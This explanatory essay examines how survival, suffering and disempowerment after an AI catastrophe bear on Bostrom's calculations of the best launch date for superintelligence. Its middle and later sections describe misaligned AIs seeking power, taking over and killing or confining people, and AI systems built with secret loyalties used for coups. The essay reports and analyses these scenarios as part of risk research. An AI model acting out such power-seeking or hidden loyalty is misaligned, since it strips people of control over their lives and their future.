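# How disempowerment and suffering count in living people's interest in the pace of AI

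## How living people's interests are turned into a launch date

Superintelligence usually means AI that would outperform people at practically every intellectual task, including scientific research. Several companies are trying to build it, and the debate over how fast they should go tends to focus on two possibilities. Such AI might speed up medicine so much that people stop dying of old age. It might also kill everyone, either because people lose control of it or because malicious people get hold of it.

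A pace calculation estimates which launch date would give people alive today the best expected lives. "Launch" here means the full deployment of superintelligence, simplified to a single event. The calculation weighs the risk of launching before the technology is safe against the harm of launching late, when many people who might have lived to see a cure will have died of cancer, heart disease or old age. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the most detailed calculation of this kind as a working paper in 2026.

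### Whose lives count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, which in this debate means people alive today. An impersonal view also counts the value of people who may or may not come to exist, so it ranks a future full of happy people above an empty one, even though nobody exists in the empty one to be worse off.

Effects on future generations carry little weight in the person-affecting view because almost any large decision changes who gets born. Couples meet at different times, different sperm fertilise different eggs, and the people of 2100 after a slow approach to superintelligence are mostly not the people who would have lived after a fast one. The choice of pace therefore makes hardly any of them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. Bostrom (2003) gave this explanation in *Astronomical Waste*.

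The two views differ greatly on how bad delay is. About 170,000 people die every day. On the impersonal view those deaths are bad, but a decade is a tiny fraction of a future that could last for billions of years, so almost any gain in safety justifies the delay. On the person-affecting view that long future doesn't count. Someone who dies the week before a successful launch loses everything the new medicine would have given her, and her loss can be weighed only against the danger that launching earlier would pose to other people now alive.

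In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that for a utilitarian who counts possible people, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and one per cent of a billion years is ten million. The answer is less clear for a person-affecting utilitarian. If nobody alive at the time would last long enough to enjoy very advanced technology, extinction would take about 40 years from each of the six billion people then living, a loss Bostrom put in the same range as world poverty and disease. If some of them might last that long, they have far more to lose both from extinction and from dying of old age first. Bostrom concluded that this possibility should push the person-affecting utilitarian towards speed, but that she must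 weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of people dying of old age before the technology arrives. He did not try to say where the balance lies.

Matthew Barnett, who writes on the economics of AI, later used this point against people who want to slow AI down. He argued that the usual case for delay relies on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. If only people now alive count, he said, it is hard to justify holding back medicine that could save billions of them to avoid a small risk of extinction. He also doubted that counting future people supports delay, because AIs that replaced humanity, unlike an asteroid that destroyed it, might build a flourishing civilisation. But he grants that delay is rational for anyone who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone.

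*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents a series of models for judging how much risk is too much to accept in developing superintelligence. Bostrom prefers to compare rapid AI development to surgery rather than to Russian roulette, the comparison its opponents often make. A patient with advanced heart disease faces a small risk of death every day, and that risk accumulates. A bypass operation carries a much larger risk on a single day, but the patient can gain many healthy years if it succeeds. The patient has a reason to wait if a better surgeon may be available next year, but may not live until then.

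The calculation also needs a unit for comparing lives that differ in length and quality. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which is a year of life multiplied by a quality weight. Here a weight of 1 stands for a year of present-day life, and 0 for a year no better than being dead. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs, and ten years at a weight of 2, in a world much better than the present one, make 20.

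Some things people want can't be measured in that unit. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. He also complained that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own wishes and hands the decision to a planner. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents an earlier one, that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis, and that one can work out how a choice would affect people without settling who ought to make it. He also regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible, mixed view. These replies are fair, but they limit the models' result to the date that best serves living people's own years of life, which may not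 be the date those people would choose.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom rounds the average person's remaining life without superintelligence to 40 years.

Bostrom puts life expectancy with superintelligence at roughly 1,400 years. He assumes that rejuvenation medicine could hold everyone at the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year. If 0.07% of people die each year and the rate never rises with age, the average life lasts 1/0.0007 years, or roughly 1,400. He calls this conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But nobody has invented such medicine, and when a commenter challenged the number,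 Bostrom answered that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk.

Let *x* be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching gives the average person more expected years than never launching if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Better lives raise the ceiling a little further. If a year after the launch is worth twice a year now, the ceiling is 98.6%, and if it is worth ten times as much, 99.7%. But the ceiling depends mostly on the length of life. If medicine after the launch adds only 20 years, for a total of 60, and quality doesn't change, the ceiling drops to 33%.

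The 97% figure describes average life expectancy under a short list of assumptions. Bostrom has denied that he means it as an acceptable level of danger. To show how little an average captures, one commenter pointed out that, by the same arithmetic, a launch certain to kill 97% of humanity and give the remaining 3% their 1,400 years would count as an improvement, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40.

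### Choosing the date

The most obvious alternative to launching now or never launching is to wait until the technology is safer. Bostrom's timing model adds this option, using four quantities.

- *m₀* is the hazard before the launch, meaning the rate at which people die. He sets it at 1/40, or 2.5% a year.
- *m₁* is the hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400, or about 0.07% a year.
- *p₀* is the probability of catastrophe if the launch happened today.
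- *r* measures how quickly that probability shrinks. If safety work removes a fraction *g* of the remaining risk each year (the safety progress rate), then *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). For 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105.

A launch after *t* years then carries a catastrophe probability of *p₀*e^(−*rt*), and the average person can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m₀t*))/*m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*) × (1 − *p₀*e^(−*rt*)) × 1/*m₁* years.

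The first term is the time a person can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies three things together: the chance of still being alive at the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow if it does. The date with the highest expected life is

*t\** = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p₀*(*m₀* + *r*) / (*m₀* − *m₁*) ],

and if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today.

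The formula is easier to follow as a comparison of the expected years of life a person loses and gains for each year of delay. Suppose the risk of catastrophe today is 20% and safety progress is 10% a year. Launching immediately gives an 80% chance of 1,400 years, or 1,120 expected years. A person who waits has a 2.5% chance per year of dying before the launch and missing those 1,120 years, so each year of delay loses about 28 expected years. Meanwhile, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of about 2.1 percentage points a year, which adds about 29.5 expected years. Including the year lived while waiting, the gain is about 30.5 years, which exceeds the loss of 28, so waiting is better.

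It does not pay for long. As the risk shrinks, each further year of work removes less of it, while the cost of waiting creeps up because there is now a better prospect to forfeit. The two are equal when the risk has fallen to

*p\** = (*m₀* − *m₁*)/(*m₀* + *r*) ≈ 18.6%.

Getting from 20% to 18.6% at this pace takes about eight months, and that is the model's optimal wait.

The same threshold explains why very slow and very fast safety progress both favour early launches in Bostrom's results. If progress is only 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk too slowly to be worthwhile, whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%. At 50% a year, the threshold is about 3.4%, but a 20% risk falls to that level in 2.6 years. At 99% a year, the wait is under ten months. Long waits require a high starting risk and progress that is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. With a 99% risk and no progress, it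 is best never to launch.

In the 20% case, the exact launch date makes very little difference to life expectancy. Waiting the optimal eight months instead of launching at once raises it from 1,120 years to just under 1,121. Even a modest concern for people beyond the present population can therefore delay the launch by years. A commenter who rebuilt the model found that people willing to give up a tenth of their expected life for future generations, which would still leave them 1,008 years, could wait 11 years instead of eight months. By then the risk would have fallen to about 6%.

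The 2.5% hazard is also too high for the first years of a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is under 0.8% of a world population of roughly eight billion. A constant 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young enough to have decades left. The model therefore counts about three times too many deaths in those first years. Replacing 2.5% with 0.8% in the threshold formula lowers *p\** from 18.6% to about 6% and lengthens the wait in the worked case from eight months to something like a decade. This is a rough correction, since the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages, but the constant hazard does overstate the harm of short delays.

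### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then adds three refinements, one on top of another.

Discounting allows for people who care less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years people could expect after a successful launch have a present value of about 33 years, and the 40 they can expect without one, about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. The highest risk at which launching today beats never launching falls from 97% to about 44%, and the best launch dates move later.

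Better quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect. If those years are twice as good, the discounted prize is about 65 QALYs and the ceiling rises back to about 72%. This effect is limited because people have to survive the launch to enjoy the life that follows. With 3% discounting and safety progress of 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would justify launching at once only if the risk were below about 34%.

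Risk aversion makes the model's optimal launch date later again. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which suggests that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Bostrom represents this by raising discounted QALYs to the power 0.74, which is near the middle of health economists' estimates of how people value length of life.

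The table gives the optimal wait in four cases from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column keeps the changes made in the columns to its left.

| Risk today, yearly safety progress | Base model | 3% discounting | Life twice as good | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | no wait | 1.1 years |
| 50%, 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
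| 80%, 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 50%, 1% | no wait | 29.1 years | no wait | 4.4 years |

Bostrom thinks the refinements shift the dates in predictable ways without overturning the basic result. That fits the first three rows, where the dates move by a few years, but it fits the last row much less well. That row assumes even odds of catastrophe and very slow safety progress, and its best date jumps from today to 29 years away and back again, depending on how people feel about the distant future and how good they expect it to be. Nobody knows the true rate of safety progress, so that row is hard to rule out.

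In his later models, Bostrom drops the simplifying assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers may learn much more about safety once they have the finished system to study, so in these models the risk falls very quickly in the first months after the system exists and more slowly afterwards. For many parameter settings, the best plan is then to build the system quickly and pause for between a few months and a few years before full deployment. Bostrom does not recommend any policy on this basis. A badly designed pause could, for example, push development into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban.

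### What a catastrophe is worth in the model

None of these changes affects the value of a failed launch. The formula for expected life has a term for a successful launch but none for a failed one. Bostrom assumes that a failed launch kills everyone at once, so a person's total is only the life she had before it. The catastrophe value, *W*, is the average value, in QALYs per living person, of what follows an AI catastrophe, and Bostrom sets it to zero throughout.

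Bostrom's equations include no survivors of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers and the public did not intend, though he acknowledges in his conclusions that it might well leave some people alive. He also gives only positive quality weights to life before and after the launch, so nobody in his models ends up with a life they consider worse than death. In one of the first objections on LessWrong, a commenter pointed out that a launch could leave large numbers of people alive in a servitude they could not escape.

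## Whether people would survive a takeover by misaligned AI

People can lose control of their lives, or suffer, only if they survive the launch. Bostrom's models leave such people out, but his conclusions partly allow for them. He defines P(doom), the probability of catastrophe, as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and adds in a footnote that it could more generally be the expected fraction of the population that dies at the launch. He also writes that the highest tolerable probability of misaligned superintelligence could be greater than his results suggest, "plausibly as high as 100%", since such AI might well not kill everyone.

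The 100% figure follows from the launch-or-never model if enough people survive and live long enough afterwards. Suppose misaligned AI is certain to take over, kills half of humanity, and lets the other half live the 1,400 years expected after a successful launch. The average person can then expect 700 years, compared with 40 without superintelligence. If the survivors live only another 40 years, the average drops to 20, which is worse than never launching. The break-even point is 80 years per survivor, at today's quality of life. Bostrom's remark therefore depends on how long and how well the survivors live, as well as on how many there are.

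Bostrom supports the idea that people might survive by citing Katja Grace's 2022 essay of counterarguments to the basic case for AI risk, two 2023 comments by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and notes by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. One of Christiano's comments replies to Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* Christiano thought a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but put the chance nearer to 50% than to 99%.

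### Why AIs might kill people, and why they might not

Greenblatt gives a much more detailed estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half the people now alive would die, averaging over the ways a takeover could go, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He warns that these are "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic.

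Killing people might help AIs to take over. An AI only a little more capable than humanity as a whole would have to worry about sabotage, missile strikes and rival AIs. One commenter on the notes thought this made an engineered virus the most plausible route to extinction. Another suggested that an AI could start a nuclear war by faking orders to launch, but Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of people.

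People might also die as a side effect of industry. AIs in full control of the Earth could build factories and power plants until the waste heat boiled the oceans, or take the planet apart for materials. They could do this without hating anyone, if they had other goals and didn't care about the people in the way. Greenblatt also thinks it possible that AIs would actively want to kill people or alter them drastically, perhaps because humans feature so heavily in AI training, but he considers this unlikely.

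The best reason to expect survivors is that AIs would give up very little by sparing people. Greenblatt thinks that moving everyone into shelters would probably delay the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the loss at well under a billionth of all the resources that AIs could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about people even slightly might accept that loss.

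An AI that didn't care about people at all might still spare them if someone else rewarded it for doing so. Greenblatt suggests that the reward might come from aliens the AI meets, or through "acausal trade", in which two parties who can't communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Acausal trade is a controversial idea, but his estimates depend heavily on it.

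People might also be useful to AIs for a time. Greenblatt pointed out that AIs may need human allies during a takeover, and that leaders of human coups often do best by keeping bloodshed low. Commenters objected that coup leaders want a population to rule and AIs would not. Greenblatt conceded that indiscriminate killing might help an AI more than it helps a coup leader. But he thought an AI that could build power gradually would have little to gain from mass killing, which could provoke a much stronger response. Soares had already dismissed the idea that people's labour would protect them, since a drone could do the work without payment.

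### How Greenblatt gets to one half

On industrial expansion, Greenblatt starts with an 85% chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive. He allows a chance of about 20% that a small motive isn't enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept even a short delay, might be racing one another, or might never get round to something that matters so little to them. This leaves about 70%, which he raises to about 75% because some AIs might care considerably more about people and others might not want rapid growth.

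| Cause of death | How many people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share die | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | about 25% of people on average | 5% |

The extinction figures add up to about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the average share of people killed to about half. He later became a little less optimistic, and in the comments he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to perhaps 35%.

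He defines death more broadly than usual. His definition includes rewiring a person's brain without her consent in a way she would consider as bad as death, and copying her mind into a computer if she would still object after thinking it over. On a narrower definition, some of the people he counts as dead would be survivors with terrible lives, so the split between deaths and survivors is even less certain than it appears from the numbers.

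The estimate also relies heavily on trade. In reply to a commenter, Greenblatt guessed that 60% of the small motive came from trade and 40% from AIs' own concern for people. He put the chance that AIs would care enough without any trade at about 35%. But Bostrom explicitly leaves aliens, trade between superintelligences and unusual decision theories out of his analysis, as "arcane" matters for later work. Replacing the original 85% with 35%, and keeping the rest of Greenblatt's reasoning, cuts the chance that most people live through the industrial expansion from about 75% to roughly a third. This adjustment is crude, but much of the survival that Bostrom cites Greenblatt for depends on considerations that Bostrom excludes.

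### The case that everyone dies

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that people would almost certainly die in such a takeover. They expect training to produce AIs with strange goals that nobody chose, and they think keeping people alive is very unlikely to be the best way to achieve such goals. In 2026 Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told reporters for Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he meant "literally everyone on the planet dying" and considered this the most likely outcome. In his 2023 post he also argued that AIs would have a reason to kill people early, because people are "clever antagonists" who could build a competitor.

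If that is right, an AI may not spare people even if doing so would take only a small share of its resources. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars. An AI might like having humans around and still prefer to do something else with every galaxy it had. The commenter compared it to a shopper who likes peaches so much more than apples that she spends her whole fruit budget on peaches, without setting aside even 1% for apples.

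Greenblatt answered that some kinds of concern don't work like this, because a person can be willing to give up a tiny share of her wealth for something however rich she turns out to be. He said that even people who try to do as much good as possible probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. He thinks AIs could pick up a similar respect for the wishes of existing creatures from ordinary commercial training, even if no one seriously tries to instill it.

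His critics replied that he was generalising from a single example, the human mind. One added that if developers had good reason to expect this much respect for people's wishes, the problem of making AI safe would be "90% solved". Greenblatt claims only that AIs would have a faint version of this respect, but a faint concern for people could take a form they would hate. An AI might store people as data or keep them in something like a zoo. It might also act on an equally faint wish to make the Earth more beautiful by removing everyone from it.

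Nobody can test either position on an AI capable of taking over, because no such AI is known to exist. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are not. Greenblatt's 50% isn't falsifiable either, and it is a guess built from smaller guesses. The galaxy argument is a reason to think an AI's slight concern for people might not save anyone, though Greenblatt's reply is a reason to think it might. Together they make near-certainty look overconfident, but they don't justify much trust in any particular number.

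Greenblatt thinks the disagreement shouldn't change most people's plans, since humanity would lose control of its future in a takeover whether or not everyone died. He is probably right on an impersonal view. But in a calculation that counts only people alive today, the fraction of them who die is one of the most important inputs.

### What researchers say when surveys ask them

The best-known survey of AI researchers doesn't provide that fraction, because its main question combines death with disempowerment. The 2023 edition, run by the research group AI Impacts, asked how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question with an audience at Harvard, reports that the median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5% and the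 mean was 16.2%.

AI Impacts published its newest round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. On the general question about the same pair of outcomes, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts also pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question. Of these researchers, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Answers varied widely, and the writer Richard Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the answer at the 25th percentile was just 1%.

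Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. It had also contacted only researchers who published in at least one of six leading venues in 2023, and it thinks this probably left out many researchers at the most advanced AI companies, which now publish less.

Even a larger or better sample wouldn't separate extinction from a takeover that some people survive. A researcher who answers 10% may mean a 10% chance that everyone dies or a 10% chance of a takeover. If she means a takeover and shares Greenblatt's view of what happens next, she believes there is a 2.5% chance of extinction and a 7.5% chance that at least some people survive without power. A model that values every failed launch at zero gives the same result for both beliefs.

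In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, forecasters who were asked about extinction alone put the chance that AI causes it this century near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Subtracting this from the AI Impacts figure would not reliably estimate the chance of disempowerment without extinction, because different people answered the two questions at different times. The gap may reflect who they were more than how many survivors they expected. To measure the difference, a survey would have to ask the same people both questions.

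Public statements by individual researchers are often clearer. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, as the L.A. Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Both figures refer to death, whereas Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Tom Chivers (2026) reported this warning under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Since Christiano had earlier thought that a takeover might well not kill billions of people, the headline may overstate his warning.

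### Averaging over people

Reading P(doom) as the expected fraction of people killed raises a difficulty even when survivors do well. The commenter who imagined a launch certain to kill 97% of people for the benefit of the other 3% was testing this reading. That launch gives the same average life expectancy as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets the long life.

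He then argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain killing to the shared gamble, because the surviving 3% could have children and carry on much of what people value. Almost everyone would find the certain killing horrible, so he concluded that the shared gamble must be at least as bad. He thought the same objection applied at lower risks. With a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the best time to launch under Bostrom's timing model is when the risk has fallen to 32%. The commenter compared this to killing about a third of humanity for the benefit of the rest.

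Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to continue, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery would also give people equal chances but extremely unequal outcomes, and some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes as such.

Bostrom is right that the comparison doesn't change his arithmetic. If the killing is random, each person has the same 3% chance of a long life in both launches, so someone who cares only about her own years has no reason to prefer one over the other. People who object to the certain killing are thinking about fairness, the wrongness of killing, or what happens to everyone else. The average leaves these out, so it can show that a launch raises life expectancy but not that the launch is justified.

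The expected-fraction reading also has a problem unrelated to fairness. It assumes that everyone either dies at the launch or gets 1,400 years, but survivors of a takeover may do neither. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a takeover that would kill half of humanity, so the expected fraction killed is 10%. In Bostrom's timing model, with safety progress of 10% a year, the best choice is to wait eight months if the risk is 20% and to launch immediately if it is 10%. Using the expected fraction as the risk removes the wait because it counts everyone who survives the takeover as if the launch had gone well.

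## How living people could lose control without dying

Someone who survives an AI takeover might keep her home, friends and savings and lose only her influence over the wider world, or she might lose everything. Either could also happen without an AI seizing power, if institutions gradually stopped needing people or if a few people used AI to control everyone else.

Personal disempowerment is the lasting loss of a person's control over her own life: where she lives, what she does and what others do to her. Collective disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future. Most writing about AI risk concerns the collective loss, but a pace calculation adds up how individual lives go, so it depends mainly on the personal loss.

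The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over a person and can make her do things she otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means losing the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. Domination and incapacitation can happen to one person at a time, while disenfranchisement happens to the species.

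Power over people doesn't always harm them. A basketball coach can decide how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. But some philosophers think people are dominated whenever they are subject to illegitimate power, even if it is never used. By that standard, almost everyone living under a sufficiently powerful AI would count as dominated, including people it left alone. Bales focuses on power that AIs actually use, which is also the kind that affects people's daily lives.

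### Misaligned AI takes power

Bales summarises the case for taking an AI takeover seriously as follows. Companies, armies and households might come to rely on huge numbers of AI systems that are better than people at most things, and some of these systems would pursue goals of their own. Money, computers and political influence help with almost any goal, so those systems might try to get more of all three until they had enough to overrule people.

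He doesn't think people would automatically lose everything if it happened. AIs might agree on rules that limit what any of them can do to people, especially if some cared about human welfare. He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AIs to become extremely powerful, and he considers the case for expecting this speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

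If AIs became that powerful, an ordinary person would have no political voice, since governments would no longer decide anything important. No court could enforce a judgment against the AIs, so her legal rights, property and income would last only as long as they allowed. She couldn't move anywhere beyond their reach, and if they considered sabotage a risk, they would have a reason to watch her. But she might keep her family, home and routine, and might get much better medicine, which the AIs could provide with little effort.

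How much control a person kept after an AI takeover could depend on how many resources the AIs were willing to use to keep her alive. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that storing people as computer uploads might take about a trillionth of the AIs' resources, roughly a thousandth of the upper estimate for preserving the Earth. AIs that cared only slightly about keeping people alive might therefore prefer uploads. An uploaded person would depend on the AIs for her body, her surroundings and whether her mind ran at all.

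A takeover could end humanity's control over its future while leaving most people in control of their own lives. AIs might claim the rest of the solar system and forbid people to build rival AIs, but otherwise let the Earth's towns and families run themselves. The opposite could happen if a misaligned AI captured a single country and the rest of the world contained it but could not dislodge it. The people trapped there would lose control of their lives, while humanity as a whole would still decide its future.

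*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats permanent disempowerment as a separate outcome from extinction and scores human influence from 0 (none) to 1 (strong and effective). It acknowledges that the score doesn't specify how influence is distributed among people. A middling score could describe a world where everyone has some influence, or one where a few people have nearly all of it. A calculation about individual lives would have to distinguish between these worlds.

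The best-known probability estimate, from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI, has a similar limitation. Carlsmith, whose report Bales draws on, broke the question into steps and guessed the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened. He gave a 65% chance that it would become feasible by 2070 to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and an 80% chance that people would have strong incentives to build them. He then gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, a 65% chance that some of the systems would seek power in harmful ways, and a 40% chance that this would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. Multiplying these five guesses gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate of an existential catastrophe from such systems to more than 10%.

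Like the survey answers, these figures combine takeovers that kill everyone with takeovers that people survive. If Greenblatt's estimate of extinction is right, about 4 percentage points of Carlsmith's original 5% come from takeovers in which at least some people live on under AI rule.

### Institutions stop needing people

People could lose power without anyone seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that institutions serve people because people control them directly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, institutions lose much of their reason to keep people satisfied, and people's direct control may weaken too.

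The changes could reinforce one another. A company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them. As wages shrank, governments would collect more of their revenue from AI companies and have more reason to pass laws that suited those companies. AI would also produce more of what people read and watch, and might persuade them to accept these changes. The result could be one that nobody would have chosen, even if each decision to hand work to an AI was sensible by itself.

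An ordinary person would probably first lose her wages and the power to strike or quit. She could still vote, but the government would have less to fear from ignoring her. If she went to court, she might struggle to understand the rules or find a human official to hear her appeal. Emigrating would help only if another country had avoided the same changes, and a country that didn't need workers might not let her in. AI services that managed her money, health and friendships could leave her with little privacy.

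A person who loses control might still be rich. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people have a shrinking share of wealth and influence but may live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can't reliably meet their needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

Countries that live off oil are the usual comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, argues that such governments have little reason to look after their citizens because their income comes from oil rather than citizens' work. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where governments have spent oil money on public jobs and subsidies while giving citizens little say in politics. The comparison is therefore better evidence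 that people would lose their political voice than that they would become poor.

If nobody could overrule the AIs that made the important decisions, a retired couple living on a generous state pension might still choose where to live and how to spend their time, and they would have lost very little personally. But if a welfare agency let an AI decide where a disabled tenant lived and who looked after her, and gave her no way to appeal, she would have lost control of her life even though democracy still worked and parliament could change the system whenever it wanted to.

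Two papers describe how people might get used to handing over decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions will remove human deliberation because they see it as slow and expensive, and that people will then lose the skills they need to challenge decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with chatbots for signs that people are giving up their own judgment. It also suggests that workers will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AIs before they compete with AIs alone. If those teams win business while producing work that doesn't reflect human values, people could lose influence even with a human nominally in charge. But a person who relies too much on a chatbot can usually stop using it, and the paper distinguishes the disempowerment it studies from the more permanent and pervasive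 kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenario for leaving out human resistance. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. People respond to what they expect. For example, customers who believe a bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, if enough people expect AI to make them powerless, they may organise against it long before it can. Jedlička therefore thinks gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described. He also expects conflict to make the future less predictable, and the people resisting AI could lose.

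Another objection is that people will still have the tools of democracy. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents, considers the worry that its plan would speed up gradual disempowerment. It answers that the remedies will be political, since humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This doesn't fully answer the argument that votes matter less once governments no longer depend on voters. But governments still depend on voters now, so the disagreement is largely about whether voters would notice the danger and act while governments and employers still needed them.

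The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is much more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he treats this outcome as the default even if developers learn to make AI do what they intend, and he doubts that people would survive it for long. Others reply that if AI obeys its owners, at least some humans will stay in control, and they could support everyone else at very little cost. People would then stay alive, but most would depend on the owners' goodwill.

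Kulveit and colleagues don't put a probability on their scenario. It also fits awkwardly into Bostrom's models, where a launch counts as a success if AI does what its owners want, cures ageing and kills nobody, even if most people have no power a century later.

### A small group takes power with obedient AI

A person who wants to seize a country normally needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to keep the government running, and enough of the public to go along. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this need by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

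"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. The head of a state or company could openly deploy AI systems that are loyal to them instead of to the law. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that armies and governments later adopt. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI and use it for planning, hacking and persuasion before anyone else could defend themselves. In all three cases the AI does what someone wants, so making AI obedient doesn't remove the danger.

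Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar (2025) notes that almost six billion people already live without free and fair elections, but that power is still fairly widely spread. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns even 1%. She summarises in *New 80k problem profile* why automation could change this: human labour would become less valuable, small groups could command large AI workforces, and one AI company might get far ahead of the rest.

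Rapid AI progress would make it harder to prevent a loss of control. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade. They suggest that, for decision-makers, this would be like living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Courts and parliaments, which are already slow, would have less time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries before any one group gets too far ahead.

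An ordinary person's losses would depend heavily on who won. She would have no legal protection against the rulers, and they could use AI to read her messages and track where she went. She could leave only if independent countries still existed and the rulers opened the border. Her income might fall to nothing or rise enormously.

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* describes how AI could make a state despotic, but also how it could make private groups so strong that the state can no longer govern them. In the second case, a person might still have all her legal rights but nobody able to enforce them.

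In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagined a version that most people wouldn't object to because they would be getting rich. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the nicest benefits wins, but a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and influence what everyone else believes. Most citizens still run their own lives, although they have lost their say over where the country is going.

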